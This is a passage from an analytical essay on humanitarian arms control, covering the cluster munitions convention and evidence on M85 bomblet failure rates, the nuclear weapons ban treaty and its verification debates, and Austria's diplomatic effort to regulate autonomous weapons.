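| Electronic self-destruction | Has a self-destruct device, which is not enough | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Makes no difference, since it already fails | Yes |
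| Result | Banned | Allowed |

The F.1 would fail on any of the first three lines. One shell spreads its submunitions over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, and they explode on whatever they hit. The BONUS shell releases two submunitions that scan for an armoured vehicle as they fall and are designed to self-destruct if they find none.

The weight requirement was the idea of Ove Dullum, a physicist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who had long discussed with Østern what a ban might look like. It is a simple way to keep out small bomblets, which a manufacturer might otherwise fit with better fuzes and describe as a new kind of weapon. A shell also has room for only a few submunitions heavy enough to meet the requirement.

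The definition contains no permitted failure rate, so anyone with a weapon's specifications can check the weapon against the list. But a weapon can also pass without evidence of how it performs in war. The coalition of organisations campaigning for the treaty had wanted no exceptions. Norway's oil fund had made a similar distinction in 2005, when it continued to allow investment in makers of target-seeking munitions with no more than ten submunitions each.

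### The evidence on the M85

The M85 had the strongest case of any ordinary cluster munition for its own exclusion from the ban. It was an Israeli bomblet with a backup device meant to set it off if the main fuze failed, and people in the field considered it the best of its type. British forces had fired it in Iraq in 2003, and many of Norway's shells contained it under a German name.

Governments claimed that less than 1% of such bomblets would fail, but they were satisfied with their ammunition and had not tested it in public. Critics suspected that producers and users had picked 1% because it was the lowest figure they could reach in a test. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, a British organisation, asked Norwegian officials why the limit was 1% and not 2%, and what analysis they had based it on. He also pointed out that the danger to civilians depends on how many bomblets an army fires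 as well as on the share that fail.

| Source | Conditions | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and British statements, 2004–2005 | None given | Less than 1% |
| British Army, late 2005 | Test firing at Hjerkinn in Norway | 2.3% |
| Norwegian forces, 2005 | Test firing | More than 2% |
| Norwegian defence scientists, September 2006 | Test firing at Hjerkinn | 1.11% |
| King, Dullum and Østern, 2007 | Combat use in Lebanon | Probably about 10% |

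The British figure became public only because Landmine Action requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Norway's defence minister did not know about the 2005 tests and kept citing 1% in the press.

The tests of September 2006 were the most thorough Norway had ever carried out on cluster munitions. Gunners fired 192 shells, each with 49 bomblets, from 17 to 21 kilometres away onto a prepared field of sand and gravel. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of each explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 did not go off. The weather was perfect and the ammunition in excellent condition, so these results were probably close to the best the weapon could do.

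Dullum could not reconcile the test results with the reports from Lebanon, and in late October he accepted an invitation from Norwegian People's Aid to go there. In Tyre he met Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations centre coordinating clearance. Dullum told him that careful tests had shown a failure rate of about 1%, and Clark replied that the real rate was much higher. Dullum then visited the sites and later said, "I had to admit that Chris was right." He first estimated the rate at between 5 and 10%.

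The full study, *M85*, appeared in late 2007, during the Oslo Process, and concluded that the failure rate in combat was probably around 10%. This estimate is less exact than a test result because it depends on knowing both how many bomblets landed and how many duds clearance teams found, so Dullum and his colleagues relied on the best-documented strikes. The Israeli bomblets were also slightly older than Norway's. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a failure rate nine times that in the Norwegian tests. At 10%, each shell leaves five duds, compared with about one for every two shells at the test rate. If Norway had fired its whole stock of 3 million submunitions, it would have left some 300,000 duds on its own territory.

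The armed forces and their scientists knew what was inside the shells, and they had a firing range and instruments that no aid organisation could have provided. Clearance workers knew what remained after a war and how people came across it. Kevin Bryant, a former British army engineer who cleared mines and had survived an explosion himself, told Belgian senators that submunitions were especially dangerous to remove because they were small and numerous and had sensitive fuzes. Clark and Colin King, the study's first author, were also former soldiers, which may have made it easier for officers to listen to them. A state without cluster munitions could have sent someone to Lebanon but could not have run the September tests.

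Støre told parliament on 24 October 2006, before Dullum had finished his visit, that the government would lead the effort for a ban, so the study did not prompt Norway's decision. The study mattered in the negotiations, where it removed the best argument for exempting weapons with self-destruct devices. If the M85 failed this often, a government could hardly claim that an older or simpler model was safe, or that its own test results were conclusive.

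### Why Britain and France gave up their stocks

Britain, France, Germany and several other states with cluster munitions went to Dublin hoping to keep some of them. They wanted exclusions from the definition, a transition period in which they could still use banned munitions, and protection for joint operations with the United States. But they could not veto the text, and if they walked out, the other states would probably finish the treaty without them.

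France acted first, announcing during the conference that it was withdrawing its M26 rockets, which made up most of its stock. It also gave up the F.1 shell in connection with the signing. The final exclusion in Article 2 allowed France to keep its BONUS shell and Germany to keep a similar one. Both countries lost their older weapons but kept the ones they expected to need against tanks.

Britain was further from accepting a ban, because it most wanted to keep the M85. In March 2005 its officials told the CCW that no more than 1% of these bomblets would fail. The army's own tests contradicted them within a year, but the data alone did not change the government's position, and it kept defending the weapon until the last week of the negotiations. British newspapers and members of parliament had followed the subject since Rappert's report, which The Independent had put on its front page, and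 in Dublin ministers had to choose in public between the M85 and the treaty. On 28 May 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

That same day the conference's president, the Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented a complete text. The delegations accepted it, and two days later all 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation. The holders did not get their transition period, but they got eight years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension, and permission to keep a small number for training in clearance. Much of what they gave up was old ammunition that they would have had to replace or dispose of anyway.

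### Joint operations and Article 21

The other concession was Article 21. Article 1 forbids a party to help anyone else do what the treaty bans. NATO members worried that their soldiers could be liable if they served in an operation where American forces used cluster munitions. A Norwegian or British officer might, for example, call for air support without knowing which bombs the aircraft carried. Canada had dealt with the same problem under the mine ban treaty with its own declaration, but this time the allies wanted the text of the new treaty to address it.

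Article 21 allows parties to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use "in cases where the choice of munitions used is within its exclusive control". Parties must also urge states outside the treaty to join, and must do their best to discourage them from using the weapons.

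The words "exclusive control" leave a wide gap, because few choices in a joint headquarters belong to one country alone. An officer could request an attack, expecting an ally to use cluster munitions, without clearly breaking this rule. Parties also disagree about whether they may let an ally store the weapons on their territory or move them across it. Campaigners argue that Article 21 covers only taking part in an operation and leaves the ban on assistance intact, while some governments read it more broadly.

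The United States took no part in the conferences but had a strong interest in Article 21. Borrie finds that American diplomatic cables, later published by WikiLeaks, support the view that the United States made an issue of joint operations to slow its allies down. This may be right, but the allies also had reason to worry, since some of their soldiers were serving under American command in Afghanistan at the time. Without Article 21, Britain would probably not have signed, and several other NATO members might have stayed out with it. Negotiators had refused a similar concession to secure American participation in the mine ban in 1997, but this time they made a smaller one to secure the participation of America's allies.

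### The convention's record

The convention has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Vanuatu was the latest to join, in September 2025. Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel have not joined.

The convention has been most successful in destroying stocks. By the end of 2023 every party that had declared cluster munitions had destroyed them, and Peru, a member of the core group, was the last to finish. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) reports that 42 parties destroyed a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Clearance has been slower, but a working paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports that 18 of the 28 parties with contaminated land have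 declared it clear.

No party to the treaty is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008, although someone used them in Mali, which is a party, in May 2026. The stigma that the treaty's supporters hoped for is much weaker among states outside it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapon in the year to mid-2026, and Mines Action Canada lists 18 states that produce it or reserve the right to. Israel announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped production, but the country has resumed production under a three-year contract to supply the United States.

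Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117, though Ukraine will be clearing duds long after the war. Russia and Ukraine both use the weapon in the war. Ukraine's use does not break a ban it has accepted, unlike its use of anti-personnel mines.

The United States has supplied many of them. American law has restricted the export of cluster munitions since 2009, but President Joe Biden set the restriction aside and made at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine almost 50,000 more rockets, missiles and shells from its own old stocks. These contain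 over 10 million submunitions and include 2,524 M26 rockets, the type France withdrew during the Dublin conference. Britain, France and Germany have sent Ukraine many other weapons, but they had no cluster munitions left and could not lawfully have sent any.

The parties to the convention adopted a five-year plan at their third review conference, in Laos in September 2026, and Timor-Leste declared that it intended to join the convention. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports that 74 parties attended, about two-thirds of the total.

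Lithuania is the only state to have left the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025), less than two weeks before the Baltic and Polish defence ministers announced that their countries would leave the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined the convention, so Norway is the only one of the six NATO members bordering Russia that is still a party.

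## The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Norway also started the next attempt to ban a weapon on humanitarian grounds but dropped out before the negotiations began. In March 2013 its government invited states to Oslo to discuss what nuclear explosions do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Four years later 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which completely bans the weapons for states that join. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did.

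The bans on mines and cluster munitions brought in governments that had stocks to destroy. The states behind the TPNW had no nuclear weapons, so the treaty can reduce arsenals only by influencing governments that reject it.

### The conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

In 2010 the parties to the NPT, including its five nuclear powers, agreed on a document that expressed "deep concern" at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland and the ICRC had pressed for this language. In 2012 Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian foreign minister who had led the effort against cluster munitions, announced a conference on these consequences, which his successor, Espen Barth Eide, hosted.

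At the Oslo conference in March 2013, delegations from 127 states heard doctors, physicists and relief agencies describe the effects of a nuclear explosion on a city. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency. India and Pakistan attended, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed among themselves to stay away, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical steps towards disarmament.

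The subject suited states without nuclear weapons. Officials from nuclear-armed states know the most about deterrence and targeting, and they can cite secret information when answering critics. But every country has doctors who can say how many burns patients its hospitals could treat. Later meetings also heard from climate scientists, who had used models to estimate that soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could reduce harvests worldwide for years. A government with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed neighbour therefore had its own reason to take part, much as Aiken had argued in 1958.

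Mexico hosted the second conference, which 146 states attended, in Nayarit in February 2014. Its chairman, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, wrote in his closing summary that the time had come for a diplomatic process leading to a "legally binding instrument". He wrote the summary on his own authority, and several umbrella states complained that it went further than the discussion had.

Attendance reached 158 states at the third conference, in Vienna that December, and included the United States and Britain. Austria ended the meeting with a national pledge to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, and Austria argued that nuclear weapons lacked an equivalent. Opponents said there was no gap because the NPT already had an article on disarmament. Austria invited other states to join its pledge, which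 became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 eventually did. Like the Oslo declaration on cluster munitions, the pledge did not specify what kind of treaty its supporters wanted.

### How the majority obtained a mandate

In autumn 2015, Mexico and its partners asked the General Assembly for a working group on legal measures for nuclear disarmament. The five nuclear powers said they could consider such a group if it worked by consensus. The sponsors refused, because under that rule the Conference on Disarmament had negotiated nothing since the 1996 test-ban treaty. They put the working group under the Assembly's rules.

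Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, important decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other decisions need a simple majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto in the Assembly, so a nuclear power could stop the process only by persuading enough other governments to vote against it. Absent and abstaining states do not count towards the total, so staying away did not help.

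The group met in Geneva in 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, and no nuclear-armed state attended. The umbrella states that attended wanted a series of smaller steps first, such as bringing the test-ban treaty into force and ending production of bomb material. Most other delegations wanted to start negotiating a ban. In August the chairman had a compromise report ready for adoption without a vote, but Australia objected and called for one. Supporters of a ban no longer needed to compromise, so they strengthened the report's recommendation that the Assembly convene negotiations in 2017.

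| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly creates the working group, December 2015 | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| Working group recommends negotiations, August 2016 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| First Committee approves a negotiating conference, October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| General Assembly confirms it, December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| Conference adopts the treaty, July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 |

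The nuclear-armed states split in the October vote. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. Ten days earlier, in a paper sent to its NATO allies, the United States had asked them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to boycott any negotiations that followed. It warned them that a ban could interfere with nuclear sharing and with visits by American ships and aircraft.

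### Four weeks of negotiation in New York

Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, presided over the negotiations, which took one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. On the first morning, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall with about twenty other representatives and asked whether anyone believed North Korea would agree to a ban. Whyte Gómez circulated a first draft in May and kept to the closing date of 7 July.

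In 1997 Costa Rica sent the United Nations a model convention, drafted by lawyers, scientists and doctors, that set out detailed stages for dismantling nuclear arsenals and provided for an agency to carry out inspections. But in 2017 most delegations preferred a short prohibition, which they could finish without the nuclear powers.

The 2017 conference was fully open to opponents of a ban, unlike the final talks on landmines and cluster munitions, but most of them chose not to come. They could not have defeated the treaty, because even if all 38 states that voted against the mandate in October had attended and voted no, the 122 supporters would still have made up about three-quarters of the vote. But they might have changed the wording. NATO members that attended the 2008 cluster munitions talks in Dublin obtained an article protecting joint operations with the United States, and the TPNW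 has no such article.

Norway was one of the states that stayed away from the treaty negotiations. A Conservative-led government under Erna Solberg had replaced the Labour-led one seven months after the Oslo conference. The new government did not join the Humanitarian Pledge and voted against holding the negotiations. It argued that a ban without the nuclear powers would not eliminate any weapons and would conflict with Norway's obligations in NATO, which had declared in 2010 that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed.

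The change of government explains why Norway left when it did, but it explains less well why Norway has stayed out. Støre, who became prime minister in 2021, sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings but has refused to sign it. In the cluster munitions talks, Norway gave up its own shells and kept the American security guarantee, but joining the TPNW would mean giving up the nuclear part of that guarantee.

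After Norway left the process, Mexico and Austria took over as hosts without any visible loss of support. By Moravcsik's test, then, Norway mattered for starting the conferences but very little after that.

The Dutch government attended the treaty negotiations because its parliament wanted it to. More than 40,000 people had signed a petition for a national ban on nuclear weapons, which led to a parliamentary debate in 2016 and a motion calling on the government to take part in international talks. Dutch aircraft train to deliver American nuclear bombs, and analysts believe the United States stores some at Volkel air base.

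On the last day of negotiations, the Netherlands asked for a vote and cast the only one against the treaty, while Singapore abstained. The Dutch representative said that the text was incompatible with NATO commitments, had inadequate verification provisions and would undermine the NPT. The objections about verification and the NPT might have led to amendments, but the NATO objection could not, because a treaty that allowed an ally to keep nuclear bombs on Dutch soil would not have been a ban.

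### What the treaty prohibits and how a nuclear power could join

Article 1 forbids parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not have another state's nuclear weapons on their territory or help anyone do what the treaty bans. The first draft did not include the ban on threats, and adding it made the treaty harder to reconcile with deterrence, which depends on a threat. The negotiators left out proposed bans on financing the weapons and on moving them through a party's territory, but some governments think the ban on assistance already covers both.

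Belonging to a military alliance does not in itself breach the treaty. Kazakhstan, an ally of Russia, is a party, and its ambassador presided over the March 2025 meeting, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. A NATO member could probably join too if it renounced any part in planning for nuclear weapons or their use on its behalf, but none has tried.

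The treaty also requires parties to help people harmed by nuclear use or testing in areas under their control, and to clean up contaminated land there. This follows the victim assistance rules of the two earlier bans. Some affected states object that the treaty gives the main responsibility to the country where the explosions took place, although it also requires other parties to help if they are able.

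Under Article 4, a state with nuclear weapons can join the treaty before or after destroying them. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties set the deadlines that the treaty had left open.

| Situation of the state | What it must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed its weapons before joining, but after 7 July 2017 | Let an international authority verify that the programme is gone; accept inspection of its nuclear material | Inspection agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks |
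| Joins with weapons | Take them out of operational status at once, submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days, and carry it out under verification | 10 years, with a possible extension of up to 5 |
| Hosts another state's weapons | Have them removed | 90 days |

Parties cannot make reservations. They can withdraw on twelve months' notice, except while they are involved in an armed conflict. A similar rule now keeps Ukraine in the mine ban treaty.

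### The dispute over verification

The treaty does not name the authority that would verify disarmament or describe what its inspectors would do. Critics said this was to be expected from drafters who had never built or dismantled a warhead. In 2019 the Swedish diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin, who led an official inquiry into whether Sweden should join, advised against it, partly because of the weak verification. The government took his advice, although Sweden had voted for the text two years earlier.

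Verifying nuclear disarmament is technically difficult. Inspectors must confirm that an object is a warhead, follow it until workers have dismantled it, and make sure that no others are hidden. Confirming that it is a warhead normally means measuring its radiation, which can reveal its design, and the NPT forbids nuclear powers to help others make weapons. One solution is an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or red light, but both sides must trust the device.

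Supporters of the treaty reply that nobody could have settled these procedures without the states whose warheads they would cover. Those states had refused to join the negotiations, and each arsenal would need its own plan. Supporters thought it more honest to set a general duty, and settle the details when a nuclear power applied to join, than to design an elaborate system that no nuclear power had agreed to.

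This is a good answer on dismantling, because the possessors had not solved the problem either. American and Russian inspectors under New START counted missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but inspectors have never verified the dismantling of warheads under any treaty. Non-possessors also have some relevant knowledge. From 2007 Norwegian institutes worked with British nuclear weapons scientists on inspection methods, and together they built a prototype information barrier. South Africa, which helped to lead the negotiations, had made six bombs and dismantled them before it revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked its production records and visited its sites. Its experience is the nearest precedent for the first route in Article 4, although six bombs are much easier to account for than the thousands that Russia and the United States hold.

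The drafters have a weaker case on the inspection of states that never had nuclear weapons. The TPNW requires these states to keep any inspection agreements they already had with the IAEA, and to have at least the standard agreement that the NPT requires. That agreement mostly covers nuclear material that the state declares. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the TPNW to make the protocol the standard.

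Brazil, one of the main sponsors of the negotiations, enriches uranium and has never accepted the Additional Protocol. It and several other delegations opposed making the protocol compulsory. They pointed out that the NPT does not require it either, and that the TPNW at least stops a party from abandoning a protocol it already has. Brazil understood inspections very well, and the sponsors left out the stricter rule to keep wide support, not out of ignorance.

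The treaty's parties are still working out how to deal with dismantling nuclear arsenals. In September 2026 the Japanese disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026) wrote in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* that they were discussing which body and which techniques could verify an arsenal's elimination. The parties have also appointed a Scientific Advisory Group. The delay has had little effect so far because no nuclear-armed state has asked to join, but a government considering joining would not know what inspections it was accepting.

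### Evidence on stigma, finance and policy

The United States, Britain and France said on the day of adoption that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party" to the treaty. They argue that it ignores the security conditions that make deterrence necessary. Supporters expected this refusal. They think a legal ban will gradually make nuclear weapons look as illegitimate as chemical ones, first to the public and investors in allied countries, then to those countries' governments.

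The best evidence on public opinion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different arguments and compare their answers. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, found that about 75% of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join and about 18% were opposed. Arguments against the treaty reduced support, but a majority remained in favour. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), a similar experiment by the same researchers in the United States, found that most Americans initially supported the treaty. Their support fell when they were given official arguments against it or told that other people opposed it.

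The two experiments suggest that public opinion would allow allied governments to join the treaty, and that a government that campaigns against it can win back part of the public. Few voters seem to choose a party on this issue, so majority support in a survey puts little pressure on ministers. Neither experiment shows that the treaty changed anyone's view of nuclear weapons, which most Japanese disliked long before 2017.

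Some investors have changed their policies. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in the world, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and at the international level. Its decision is a better example of the treaty's influence than that of Norway's oil fund, which had excluded such companies more than ten years before the treaty existed. Divestment may embarrass companies that make missiles or warheads, but there is no sign that it has delayed a weapon. These companies earn their money from government contracts and can usually find other shareholders.

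Supporters also point to how hard the United States worked against the treaty. According to Swedish press reports, its defence secretary, James Mattis, warned Sweden in 2017 that signing could damage military cooperation. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the fifty ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had joined, calling their decision "a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw, according to a letter obtained by the Associated Press. The United States evidently feared that the treaty would affect its allies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it changes nothing. But a state may oppose a treaty because of the effects it might have later, and so far American pressure seems to have worked on the allies.

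The treaty may have had more influence on what governments say about nuclear threats. In June 2022, after Russian leaders had hinted at nuclear use in the war in Ukraine, the parties condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia and five other nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners see a connection between the two statements, but China and India had their own reasons to warn Russia, and the G20 would probably have said something similar without the treaty.

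The evidence on the policies that matter most favours the sceptics. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement by the Arms Control Association, an American organisation that supports disarmament, credits the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. But it finds that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear powers, and lists attacks on nuclear facilities, threats to resume testing and rapidly rising spending over the previous five years. War and rivalry between the great powers caused most of this, but if a stigma against nuclear weapons had taken hold among policymakers, it should still have had some visible effect on their plans.

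Umbrella states have moved further from the treaty since 2022. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the first two meetings but not to the third, in March 2025. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. The third meeting adopted a declaration that nuclear deterrence rests on a risk to everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence any multinational forum had issued, and notes that European NATO members were then debating whether to accept French nuclear protection or even build their own nuclear weapons.

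The other charge is that the TPNW damages the NPT by dividing its parties and offering non-nuclear states a rival forum with weaker inspections. The NPT's parties were already divided before 2017, and that division was one of the causes of the ban. No party to the TPNW has left the NPT. Three NPT review conferences in a row have failed, none of them because of a dispute over the TPNW. The 2015 conference failed two years before the TPNW was adopted, over plans for a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied, and the dispute in 2026 was over Iran. AFP's *NPT再検討会議、重要項目削除も成果文書採択できず 3回連続* quotes the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) as blaming the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies, though ICAN is hardly neutral, having won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its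 work on the ban.

### Membership and the first Review Conference

The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these states are a majority of the world's countries, but the number of parties has risen by only two since February 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Of the states that brokered earlier treaties, Ireland and Mexico are parties, but Canada, Norway and Sweden, all now in NATO, are not. Switzerland and Iran voted for the text in 2017, as Sweden did, but have never signed it.

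The first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa and was due to end on 4 December. Its main task was to review the fifty-point action plan the parties adopted in Vienna in 2022 and agree on priorities for the next five years. The agenda included an international trust fund for victims and contaminated land, which the parties have discussed for several years but not yet set up. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that governments in the general debate called for progress on verifying disarmament and said that the treaty complements the NPT.

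South Africa used its own past to answer the claim that disarmament must wait for a safer world. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters that growing instability made eliminating the weapons more urgent (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). The example is less encouraging than he implied, because South Africa gave up its bombs as the Cold War and its regional conflicts were ending. The Arms Control Association asked the treaty's parties to concentrate on nearer-term aims, including a freeze on the size of the major arsenals and new talks between the United States and Russia. States without nuclear weapons can press for such steps, but any agreement would again be a bargain between the states that have them.

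Japan did not send an observer. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that attending "would send the wrong message" because the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's policy of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). The mayor of Hiroshima replied that the decision went against the wishes of the survivors.

On 3 December, Mabhongo urged Japan and other states under a nuclear umbrella to recognise that deterrence increases the risk of proliferation (Jiji Press, *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*). The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, was due in Paris the same day to sign a declaration on nuclear deterrence with France, which is enlarging its arsenal (*Denmark says it will sign nuclear deterrence plan with France*, 2026).

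## Austria and the effort to regulate autonomous weapons

Several of the governments behind the nuclear ban were also seeking rules for autonomous weapons, which armies had only begun to use. Austria, which drafted the mine ban and hosted the 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons, has led this effort. Israel's Harpy drone, an early autonomous weapon, circles an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the transmitter. AI makes it possible to build weapons that search for vehicles or people, which are much harder to identify than a radar.

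The parties to the CCW have a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

These talks are the closest existing test of whether states can broker rules for an AI technology in which they do not lead. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* lists Russia and the United States among the leading developers of AI weapons. China and Israel also have large programmes. None of the states pressing hardest for a treaty has a programme on that scale, though some have relevant industries. The Austrian company Schiebel, for example, sells a helicopter drone to armed forces in several countries. Autonomy depends largely on software, so an update could let a drone that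 once needed an operator choose its own targets.

### Talks under the consensus rule

The CCW parties first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in May 2014, and the expert group began work in 2017. The next year Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to keep these weapons under human control. In 2019 the parties instead endorsed eleven guiding principles, which created no new obligations but confirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the December 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the conference did not agree on a mandate.

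Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block such proposals. The rule also affected the mandates that the parties agreed on. In November 2023 they asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in no more than twenty days of meetings over two years. A government that opposed a treaty could help to draft these elements without conceding that they would become binding.

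Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, used this ambiguity to get governments working on a text. According to UN Transcripts, he told the closing session in September 2026 that he had suggested a single "rolling text" in 2024 and had built it from the states' own proposals. Delegations could then argue about particular wording and leave legal status for later.

The consensus rule also kept the main military powers in the talks, since no majority could outvote them. But Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that by 2024 many governments were frustrated with the group's lack of progress after years of deliberation.

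### Austria's resolutions in the General Assembly

In autumn 2023 Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. With a group of 43 states, it introduced the first resolution there on autonomous weapons, according to nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. In the text, they cited an "urgent need" to act and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to report on governments' views. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) notes that Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had just called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

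The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports the debate. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people. Russia objected that the resolution would undermine the CCW.

Austria and its partners have returned every year with a text that asks for more.

| Year | Main request | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
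|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements in the CCW "with a view to future negotiations" | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 for, 5 against | – |

The 2026 figures are from October's committee vote because the full Assembly normally votes in December. The majority has stayed about the same size while the requests have become stronger, so few supporters seem to have objected to the idea of negotiations once it appeared in a resolution. By Moravcsik's test, Austria's contribution is moderate. Any of its co-sponsors could have proposed the first resolution, but none had done so in nine years of talks in Geneva.

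Other states helped build this majority. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference at which Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty, and the Philippines hosted a meeting for its region that December. Both countries also joined in proposing a draft protocol to the CCW that year. Austria introduced the 2025 resolution on behalf of 21 other states, including Mexico, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone, and told the committee that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority.

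Austria held its own conference in Vienna in April 2024, and 144 states attended. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who led the effort to build the first atomic bomb. The chairman, Alexander Kmentt, had also worked on Austria's nuclear pledge ten years earlier. In his summary, he called for urgent work towards a legal instrument. Unlike Axworthy in Ottawa, however, Austria did not invite the delegates to return and negotiate one by a set date.

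The consultations in New York followed in May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) says they would be open to every UN member, as well as to scientists, companies and campaigners. Only 128 states belong to the CCW, so more than sixty others could now take part. Governments could also discuss human rights, ethics and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which had received less attention in Geneva. But the consultations were informal and could not adopt a text.

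Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, wanted another round of talks in New York and a resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) instead encouraged "further exchanges" without scheduling any, and called on the CCW parties to finish their work. Austria was still using the Assembly to pressure the CCW and had not yet tried to replace it.

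### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, one prohibiting some autonomous weapons and the other limiting how armies use the rest. The limits could cover the kind of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the operator's ability to stop an attack. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably be lawful, because it fires at objects in a small area while the crew watches. A swarm of drones sent to spend several hours searching a town for fighters probably would not be.

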